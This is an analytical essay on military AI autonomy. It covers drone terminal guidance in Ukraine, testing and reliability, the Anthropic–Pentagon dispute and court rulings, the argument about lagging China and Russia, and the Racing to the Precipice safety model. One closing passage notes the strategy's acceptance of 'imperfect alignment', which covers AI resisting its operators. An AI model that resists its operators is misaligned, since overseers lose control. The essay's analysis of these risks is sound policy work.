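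The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both may be right, since the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. The new doctrine doesn't abolish the directive's reviews, but it suggests that the Pentagon expects to replace approval of each attack with supervision, which the directive already allows.

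### Drones that lose their signal

The best combat evidence on the value of autonomy comes from small attack drones in Ukraine. A pilot normally steers the drone over a radio link, using video from its camera. The link tends to fail near the target, because defenders put jammers beside what they want to protect and because hills and trees block the signal as the drone descends. A drone without its own guidance then usually misses.

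Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this last stretch. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it. The software then tracks the vehicle from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the pilot can no longer see anything.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar's study for the think tank CSIS, reported that autonomous navigation software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each drone has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, an army needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average, which is five to ten without the software and fewer than two with it. If a drone costs $500 and the software adds $100, each hit costs $2,500 to $5,000 without the software and $750 to about $860 with it. The army also needs fewer pilots, who are harder to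 replace than drones.

Other estimates of the hit rate without AI are higher, which makes the improvement from AI smaller. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit with 30–50% of their drones, although new pilots might manage only 10%. He predicted about 80% with AI. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. A hit rate of 80% would be 1.6 times a starting rate of 50%, or eight times a starting rate of 10%.

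None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. Skilled units may have received the better drones first, so some of the improvement may be due to their pilots. Developers also have a commercial reason to report large improvements, and the advantage may shrink as defenders learn to use smoke, decoys and nets. Even half the improvement Bondar reported would be important to an army short of pilots.

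However, this improvement doesn't require a weapon that chooses its own targets. The pilot chooses the target before the software takes over, so a drone of this kind is semi-autonomous under the American directive. A rule that required a person to approve each attack would preserve nearly all of the benefit, whereas a ban on developing such software would remove it and severely harm Ukraine.

The approval rule would matter when a drone loses its link before the pilot has seen a target. A drone like the Russian V2U could reportedly carry on, while one that needed approval would have to turn back or crash. Bondar's percentages don't measure how much an army gains from this extra autonomy. Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. However, the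 cable is heavy, can snag and limits the drone's range.

### When approval costs too much

Missile defence is the clearest case where waiting for approval could be disastrous. An anti-ship missile that appears over the horizon 20 kilometres away reaches the ship in 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 22 seconds at 900. An officer who takes ten seconds to approve a shot uses 15% of that time against the slower missile and 45% against the faster one. If eight missiles arrive together and the officer considers each in turn, approval takes 80 seconds, and the ship may be sunk before the officer finishes.

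This is why American rules have long allowed supervision rather than approval for such defences. The captain still decides when to switch on the automatic mode. Mistakes are also less likely than in a city, because very few civilian objects fly just above the water towards a warship at several hundred metres a second.

A strike on a bridge is at the other extreme. The bridge won't move, and planners may spend days on the attack, so waiting a few minutes for a commander to check the final target has almost no military disadvantage. A mobile rocket launcher that fires and drives away falls between the two. It would rarely escape because a nearby operator took thirty seconds to think, but it might if the request had to pass through a distant headquarters.

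When jamming cuts the link to a drone, its operator can't approve a strike. The army can either give up the attack or have the operator approve targets in advance. For example, he might approve strikes on any tank within a certain valley for the next 20 minutes. This still limits the weapon, but the operator is approving a description of a target without having seen the object the drone will hit. His approval means less as the period gets longer and the area gets larger.

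A general requirement for human approval would therefore make forces much less effective in a few tasks but have little effect in many others. Exempting missile defence would remove much of this disadvantage. Deep attacks through heavy jamming would remain difficult, and they are also the attacks in which a supervisor could do least to correct a mistake.

### What unreliable weapons cost

Speed is much less useful if the weapon attacks the wrong target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew had very little time to question the classification. Requiring human judgment couldn't compensate for bad information and a short deadline.

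Even an apparently accurate weapon can make many mistakes when targets are rare. Suppose drones recognise 90% of tanks and mistake 5% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In an area with ten tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, they would attack nine tanks and ten civilian vehicles. More than half of the vehicles attacked would be civilian, although the drones classified about 95% of all vehicles correctly. If an operator approved the nine real tanks and rejected nine of the ten false alarms, the drones would attack only one civilian vehicle, and the army would waste nine fewer drones.

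These numbers are invented, and the same software might do very well on a front line with no civilian traffic. But the example shows why a commander can learn little from a single accuracy figure. Journalists have reported failures in Maven's software, which gives us a reason to expect that real systems will sometimes perform worse than the one described here.

Proving that a weapon rarely fails takes many trials. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. If every trial destroyed a $500 drone, the test would cost $1.5 million, which a large army could easily afford, and at 100 flights a day it would take a month. For a $1 million missile, the same test would cost $3 billion,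 so testers have to depend on simulations, which may contain the same mistaken assumptions as the weapon.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the war. A perfect record on a test range can become irrelevant if the enemy covers his trucks with branches, and a software update may require testers to start again. Testing can provide only partial proof, so demanding near-certainty would amount to not fielding the weapon.

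Delaying a weapon can also get soldiers killed. If they wait six months for guidance that would triple their hit rate, they are less protected in the meantime. When software only steers a drone towards a vehicle the pilot has chosen, the usual failure is a miss, so it makes sense to field it quickly with light testing. When the software chooses the vehicle, a failure can kill people nobody meant to attack, so a few months of testing are much easier to justify. An army can test the second kind of software for longer and still use both.

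### Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out

Anthropic made the same distinction about reliability when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their contracts were looser than those of ordinary customers and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon was content with these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

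Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models it had delivered, and it had no technical means of enforcing the written exclusions.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted a new clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar clause compulsory in all the department's AI contracts as part of a new AI strategy.

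In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two exclusions. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble scattered records into a complete picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. On weapons, he objected mainly that current models were not reliable enough. He called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and thought even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making them more reliable. The company was therefore asking for proof and safeguards first, rather than a permanent ban on these weapons.

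The Pentagon denied that it wanted the excluded uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable". He objected to a supplier having a veto over the military, so the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how the Pentagon used Claude that spring than about the uses themselves.

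Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, added practical reasons in a memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the company had claimed a role in approving operations. He later explained the second point by describing a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions.

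If Michael described the meeting accurately, this was a serious military objection. Calling a company in San Francisco would be slower than asking any officer, and the person who answered would have no responsibility for the troops. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more generally that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could know the company's rule in advance, and the call would have been a way to get an exception. The Pentagon could also plan around the rule by keeping another company's software for the restricted tasks.

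Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. He said he would otherwise declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the exclusions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

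President Trump responded the next day by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. That week the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. On 4 March, when Anthropic received the designation, Michael was still exchanging draft contract terms with Amodei and wrote that he thought "we are very close here".

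### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly to cover manipulation by any person.

The courts' first decisions differed. On 26 March the California court suspended the government's measures, though it left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference in how the military obtained AI during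 a war. MeriTalk reported at the time that Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The evidence for a security risk was Michael's four-page memo. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. That left only the argument that the Pentagon didn't trust the company. About a week later, Michael said that the label still applied, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

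The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority found the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. It was enough that Anthropic could shape Claude not to do certain things. The company might be unable to alter a delivered model, but it trained each new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old ones forever.

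The rulings are compatible as readings of two laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. But they conflict over why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit attributed its action to the company's refusal of a contract term. Lin's account fits the sequence of events better, because the Pentagon had accepted the same exclusions for two years and continued to negotiate after declaring the company a threat.

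The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about training is sound up to a point, because a company that trains a model decides much of how the model behaves. But the same is true of every company that might replace Anthropic, so the Pentagon can't use that control to choose which supplier to exclude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Until the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon may continue to remove Claude and to forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon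 work. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

### Who paid for the supplier's limits

A company that refuses a customer's terms expects to lose the contract, which in Anthropic's case was worth at most $200 million over two years. But Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers asked about the consequences of working with Anthropic. One partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to weapons.

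Anthropic itself forecast the loss of billions, in a lawsuit where it had good reason to emphasise the damage, and the March injunction stopped the broadest measures. Still, the forecast loss was at least ten times the contract's maximum value. Most of it would have come from the government's punishment, and very little from losing the sale.

The exclusions seem to have hindered the military very little before the dispute. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had not slowed the armed forces' use of its models. Apart from the negotiations over the exclusions, government customers had given the company only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The main refusal the government cited in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial version. The Pentagon may have expected the exclusions to matter more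 later, especially since, according to its new targeting doctrine, it anticipates more autonomous systems.

Removing Claude did more damage. Central Command could not do without it when the war with Iran began, and contractors had to rebuild products that depended on it. Trade associations told the California court that companies had lost contracts and had to rearrange their work without clear guidance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that, after the September ruling, contractors may also have to find and report any use of Claude in their government work, including by subcontractors. The Pentagon has not published a comparison of Claude with whatever replaced it, so outsiders cannot tell how much performance the military lost. If the replacements are about as good, the damage may be mostly months of disruption.

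The government evidently still values some of Anthropic's products. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 on a cloud service built for government. Some participants in an earlier trial had reported, by their own count, at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. Anthropic did not say how many were serious or how many had been fixed.

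The Pentagon also may not have gained the freedom it wanted. OpenAI, which agreed to supply the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its place, says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those exclusions sound much like Anthropic's. They may leave more of the interpretation to the Pentagon, and in a leaked memo to his staff Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. If OpenAI's limits mean what they appear to mean, the Pentagon made a costly change of supplier and ended up with similar restrictions.

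One supplier's refusal is a weak way to prevent autonomous weapons. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the company could not have detected a breach of its terms. Refusal would matter more if every capable supplier did the same, but the September ruling makes that less likely. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning could apply to a logistics company that refused to send its employees into a war zone without protection.

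The ruling could also make it harder for the military to learn which products are unreliable. A company that doubts its model is fit for some task now has a reason to leave that doubt out of a contract. The Pentagon would then have to find the weakness through its own testing, and it has cut the staff who oversee that testing.

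## Whether restraint would put the United States behind its rivals

Anthropic's exclusions had barely slowed the armed forces, but the Pentagon also had a more general reason to object to them. It believes that restraint could make the United States lose its lead over China and Russia. To test this argument, we define a lag as a militarily significant shortfall in what a country's forces have in the field, so a rival's research paper or parade isn't enough to show one.

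Two official documents set out the case. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026, one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race and says that "speed wins". The strategy aims to put new commercial models in soldiers' hands within 30 days of public release, and it creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law.

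The other document is the 2021 *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body that Congress created. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The *Final Report* warned that the United States could lose its military-technical advantage within a decade. It said that people could not keep up with drone swarms, missiles or AI-enabled cyberattacks without AI of their own, and that trying to would be "an invitation to disaster".

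Together, the documents support an argument with five premises.

1. Military AI gives a large advantage to the side that has it.
2. China and Russia will not hold back.
3. Restraint is what would slow the United States.
4. Lost ground is hard to regain.
5. Falling behind is worse than the dangers of racing.

The argument is strongest as a warning about a war that starts suddenly. If China attacked Taiwan with large numbers of autonomous weapons and the United States had declined to build any, it would have no time to build its own. A government that had waited for proof that the weapons mattered would get that proof only by losing, when it was too late to act on it.

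However, all five premises have to be true. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. A cautious government might still act on a one-in-three chance of losing a war, but it would be less willing to accept every danger of acting.

The NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but endorsed the Pentagon's existing reviews and wanted more testing, whereas Hegseth's strategy lists testing among the "blockers" to remove. Someone can therefore accept the commission's case and still support restraints such as reviews and testing.

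### How large the advantage is

Software that keeps a jammed drone on course, or fires at an incoming missile in time, helps an army. But these benefits are not enough to support the argument that restraint would put the United States behind its rivals, which depends on the claim that AI could decide who wins a war.

The American campaign against Iran is a useful test. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports an official's estimate that image-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. The official estimated that the number rose to 5,000 when the Pentagon added Claude to the Maven system.

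American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, the military could process targets about 15 times as fast as it struck them on average, so something other than the software's speed must have limited the attack on most days. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not bring strategic success or change how America fights.

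Another reason to doubt that restraint would put the United States behind is that it apparently kept its lead through five years of slow military adoption of AI. The NSCAI said the armed forces had to be ready for AI by 2025, but they missed that date by a wide margin. In August 2026, Steckler found that they mostly used AI for narrow tasks such as sorting intelligence. Yet Hegseth's strategy, written after the deadline, describes building on an existing American lead.

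This doesn't refute the commission's prediction, which covers the decade to 2031. Iran was also much weaker than the United States, so the war is weak evidence about a fight against an equal. No army with large autonomous forces has yet fought an army without any, so the advantage is still a forecast for whole wars, though it is well supported for particular tasks.

### What China says and what it is trying to buy

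China has said at the talks in Geneva that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable. Its 2022 working paper lists five features of such weapons: they carry a lethal payload, involve no human at any point in their task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that go beyond what people expect.

A weapon seems to need all five features to count, and almost no weapon has all five. A drone that chose its own targets but obeyed a recall signal would remain acceptable. Few generals would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that attacked their own troops along with everyone else. China could therefore keep its word and still field every kind of autonomous weapon that worries American planners.

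China is certainly working on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 report, noted that China was exporting armed drones with autonomous functions. The maker of one, the Blowfish A3, advertised that the drone could carry out lethal strikes autonomously. At a military parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

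*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul) gives more detailed evidence from thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA sought AI for every domain of war, including software that combines data from many sensors and software that helps commanders decide. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the PLA can also draw on civilian companies. A Chinese company would find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse its country's military in public.

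But a request for proposals shows what an army wants to buy, which may not work yet. The American drone force would also look much larger than it is if we judged it by the Pentagon's announcements. The evidence in *Wish List* therefore establishes China's intentions far better than its fielded capability.

Chinese experts describe serious obstacles to their military's use of AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, studied their writing and warned that it is difficult to know where either country's military stands. According to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the study, these experts worry about the PLA's data collection and management, its advanced sensors, and its weak testing standards. They also doubt that it can keep its communications working in a major war or build AI that soldiers can trust. The United States has several of these problems too.

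Bresnick adds in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that China depends on foreign chips for its most demanding AI and may not have enough skilled military personnel. The PLA's centralised decision-making could also prevent it from getting the full benefit of decision-support software, because an officer who has to wait for permission from above gains little from a recommendation made in seconds.

Chinese experts may complain about obstacles to get a bigger budget, and published articles leave out secret work. But it seems unlikely that so many experts would invent the same weaknesses, and their complaints are relevant to how China would behave in a race. The NSCAI said there was little evidence that China or Russia had procedures as rigorous as the American ones. The Chinese experts' concern about poor testing standards supports this, but they regard poor testing as a handicap. CSET points out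 that many of them want trustworthy military AI, contrary to some American accounts.

CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* reports on a review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles, in which many defence experts worried that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war. Their fears suggest that China might see some limits as in its own interest, although these experts don't command the PLA, and a government can build a weapon it fears.

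Nothing China has promised will keep it from developing autonomous weapons, but it may well hold back from fielding ones that its own officers don't trust.

### Russia's record in Ukraine

Russia's conduct more clearly supports the view that rivals won't restrain themselves. The NSCAI observed that Russia had used poorly performing ground robots in Syria and was willing to field weapons it had barely tested. In Ukraine it has deployed the V2U, which reportedly chooses its own targets, and it has obtained American Nvidia chips for its drones through grey-market suppliers, according to Steckler.

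The war also shows how little a country gains by being willing to use autonomous weapons. Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of uncrewed systems a year, most of them small drones whose effectiveness depends on their pilots. Russia got ahead for a time with fibre-optic drones, which still need a pilot. Ukraine was slower to adopt them because senior officers thought the cable looked primitive. Scruples about autonomy had little to do with either country's lead.

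Ukraine has been fighting for its survival and has had every reason to give machines more freedom, yet it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Steckler explains that people still outperform the available autonomous systems. For now, the shortage of good software restrains both Ukraine and Russia more than any rule does. If either army gets software that outperforms a pilot, both will probably use it, and an army that had refused to study the technology would then be at a serious disadvantage.

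### The missile gap

Governments can also be wrong about who is ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence predicted that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap" that this would create. In fact, the United States was ahead. Satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had built very few missiles, and an American estimate of September 1961 put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The true number was probably 10 or fewer.

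The error came from assuming that the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could. Soviet leaders encouraged it by boasting, and American politicians and air force officers had reasons to believe them. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the American advantage in warheads was larger than planned or necessary, because planners had prepared for a faster Soviet build-up. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, although historians disagree about how far the American build-up caused this.

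The missile gap is a reason to distrust projections based on a rival's factories and announcements, and Chinese procurement requests are the same kind of evidence. A drone gap would be harder to disprove, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not whether the software in its drones works.

Some reported gaps are real. The Soviets did lead in launching satellites, and in 1949 they tested an atomic bomb years before American intelligence thought most likely. The precedent shows that finding out whether a gap is real is very valuable, and that a claim to be behind needs evidence about weapons in service. It doesn't show that ignorance should lead to inaction, because in 1958 nobody in Washington could be certain that the gap was false.

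### What slows the American military

If restraint is what holds the United States back, a study of why its military adopts AI slowly should find evidence of it. Steckler's study of autonomous drones draws on interviews with officials, soldiers and companies, and sorts the barriers to adoption into eight groups. It does not estimate how much of the delay comes from ethical limits, but its examples give a rough idea.

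| Barrier | Example | Did ethical limits play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection software performs about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | No |
| Culture | The Army spent a decade pairing Apache helicopters with an unsuitable drone | No |
| Bureaucracy | The armed services made one urgent drone programme use their existing contracts instead of faster ones | No |
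| Politics | Congress kept an outdated drone in service; Google employees protested against Project Maven | In the second case |
| Industry | American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | No |
| Testing | An uncrewed Navy helicopter flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Perhaps a little |
| Integration | A warship's captain postponed an AI update during fighting because of doubts about using it | No |
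| Oversight | Armed aircraft waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to attack | Yes |

In 2023 the Biden administration launched the urgent programme, Replicator, and promised several thousand cheap autonomous drones within two years. By August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, had already struggled against Russian jamming, and competed with Ukrainian drones that cost less than $1,000.

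Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no separate budget and depended on money from the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of officers chose the drones, and some members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition. None of these problems concerned whether a human should approve an attack.

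Manufacturing may be an even larger problem. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. Chinese companies supply 90% of the American commercial drone market, but American law limits Chinese parts in weapons. One manufacturer told CNN that this limit made drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build in the United States. The limit is a kind of restraint, but it is meant to avoid dependence on an enemy, and people who argue that restraint would put the United States behind its rivals generally support it.

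Ethical protests by Google's employees in 2018 led the company to let its Project Maven contract lapse. But the Pentagon found other suppliers, and Maven became the system that processed targets in Iran. Rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may use force, delay attacks more directly than such protests do. An hour's wait for permission can let an enemy escape. But those rules also applied to crewed helicopters, so the delay would have existed without any policy on autonomous weapons.

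The people who warned about a lag gave similar diagnoses. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that the NSCAI didn't want debates about ethics to "paralyze AI development". Two years later, Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called the shortage of skilled people the "single greatest inhibitor" to fielding AI. Hegseth's strategy removes suppliers' usage limits, but most of the blockers it lists are in areas such as data sharing, security approvals, contracts and hiring.

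Restraint could still become the main cause of delay once the military fixes the others. Suppose a weapon takes seven years to reach the troops, including six months of legal and ethical review. Abolishing the review would save 7% of that time. If reforms cut everything else to a year and a half, the same six months would be a quarter of the total. A strict ban would matter even more, because no reform elsewhere could make up for it. So the premise is mostly false of the restraint America has practised, but it could be true of stronger restraint.

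Testing is a special case because it can speed up adoption. The captain who postponed the update lacked confidence in the system, and commanders cannot simply order a crew to trust it. Steckler also blames limited early testing for the Switchblade's poor performance in Ukraine. He wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing and oversight rather than dismantle them, and criticises a 2025 order that, by his figures, cut the testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. The Brennan Center put the staff cut at about half. Either way, the Pentagon reduced a form of restraint that its soldiers have a strong interest in keeping.

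Testing can also be quick. Ukraine cut its approval process for drones from one to two years down to as little as two weeks, partly because soldiers can throw away a cheap drone that doesn't work. That would be a poor way to test software that decides whom to kill, since the people harmed by its mistakes may not be the soldiers who report them.

### Leads that last and leads that don't

The NSCAI argued that advances in AI build on one another and bring "significant first-mover advantages". If so, a few years of restraint could leave the United States permanently behind. That depends on what the lead consists of.

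A drone design is easy to copy. The United States had been behind Iran in cheap long-range drones, but it caught up on one design in months by reverse-engineering the Iranian Shahed, which Russia had used in large numbers against Ukraine. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for the American version, the LUCAS attack drone, in the summer of 2025. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later.

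Guidance software seems to spread quickly too. One Ukrainian company sells a $300 module that steers a drone to its target, and anyone who captures one can study it. The use of fibre-optic drones spread from one side of the front to the other. An army that lets its rivals develop such devices first may even save money, because it can skip their failed designs.

Factories and supply chains take much longer to match than drone designs. A country that needs a million drones also needs the factories to build them, which it can't copy from a captured drone. Ukraine has spent years trying to stop using Chinese drone parts and still can't do without them. The LUCAS design is encouraging, but Steckler notes that nobody knows how many SpektreWorks could make.

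Advanced chips are the clearest lasting advantage, and for now the United States and its allies hold it. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, use the PLA's procurement documents to argue for keeping American chips out of China. But the advantage is not secure. Schmidt and Work pointed out in 2021 that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and Russia's use of Nvidia hardware shows that small chips for drones are hard to control.

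Experience also takes time to build. Soldiers in Ukraine say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. An army that receives new weapons has to change its training, supply and tactics before it can use them well. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine would get F-16 fighters, a design that had been in service for over 40 years. The first ones didn't arrive until August 2024, and they took several more months to have much effect.

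These differences affect how much the United States would lose through restraint. If it made drones in large numbers, trained people to use them and required a person to approve each target, it would keep nearly everything that takes years to build. It would lack some software, but it could develop and test that software without fielding it. If it also stopped research on military autonomy, it would lose experience too. Hegseth's strategy lists computing power, private investment and 20 years of combat data among America's advantages, and the United States would keep all three if an officer had to approve attacks.

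But catching up in months only helps if the war lasts that long. Ukraine had time to adapt, and the United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. A war over Taiwan might be decided sooner. Prototypes, factories and trained units are therefore valuable even under a policy of restraint, because they would let the United States reverse that policy faster.

The United States can also lose a lead without exercising restraint, as the Army did with drones. In 2006 the Army teamed drones with Apache helicopters in Iraq, and a commander said that success rates rose from 80% to as much as 95%. Ten years later, a general dismissed calls for more drones on the grounds that the Army had more than anyone else. Other countries then developed the cheap drones that now dominate the fighting in Ukraine.

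### When it makes sense to race

Hegseth states the last premise outright in his strategy, telling the military to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". That phrase probably covers more than AI that resists its operators, and the strategy contains no estimate of either danger. Critics of the NSCAI made the opposite assumption in 2021, when they said its proposals could drive an "irresponsible" arms race, according to the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*.

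Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its progress is *c* − *s*, so choosing more safety slows it down, and the team with the most progress wins.

The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone, which every team values at 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The number of teams and the importance of skill relative to risk-taking can also vary.

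Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the other team must choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e* to stay ahead.

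If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead grows to 0.4, the chance falls to 20%. If the lead stays at 0.1 but enmity falls to 0.2, the chance is 50%.

This gives the lag argument some support, because a country with a large lead can be careful and still stay ahead. But the lead only helps if the country uses it to improve safety. Hegseth's strategy claims a lead and proposes to accept more risk, which in the model gives up the main benefit of being ahead. Reducing enmity works as well as increasing the lead.

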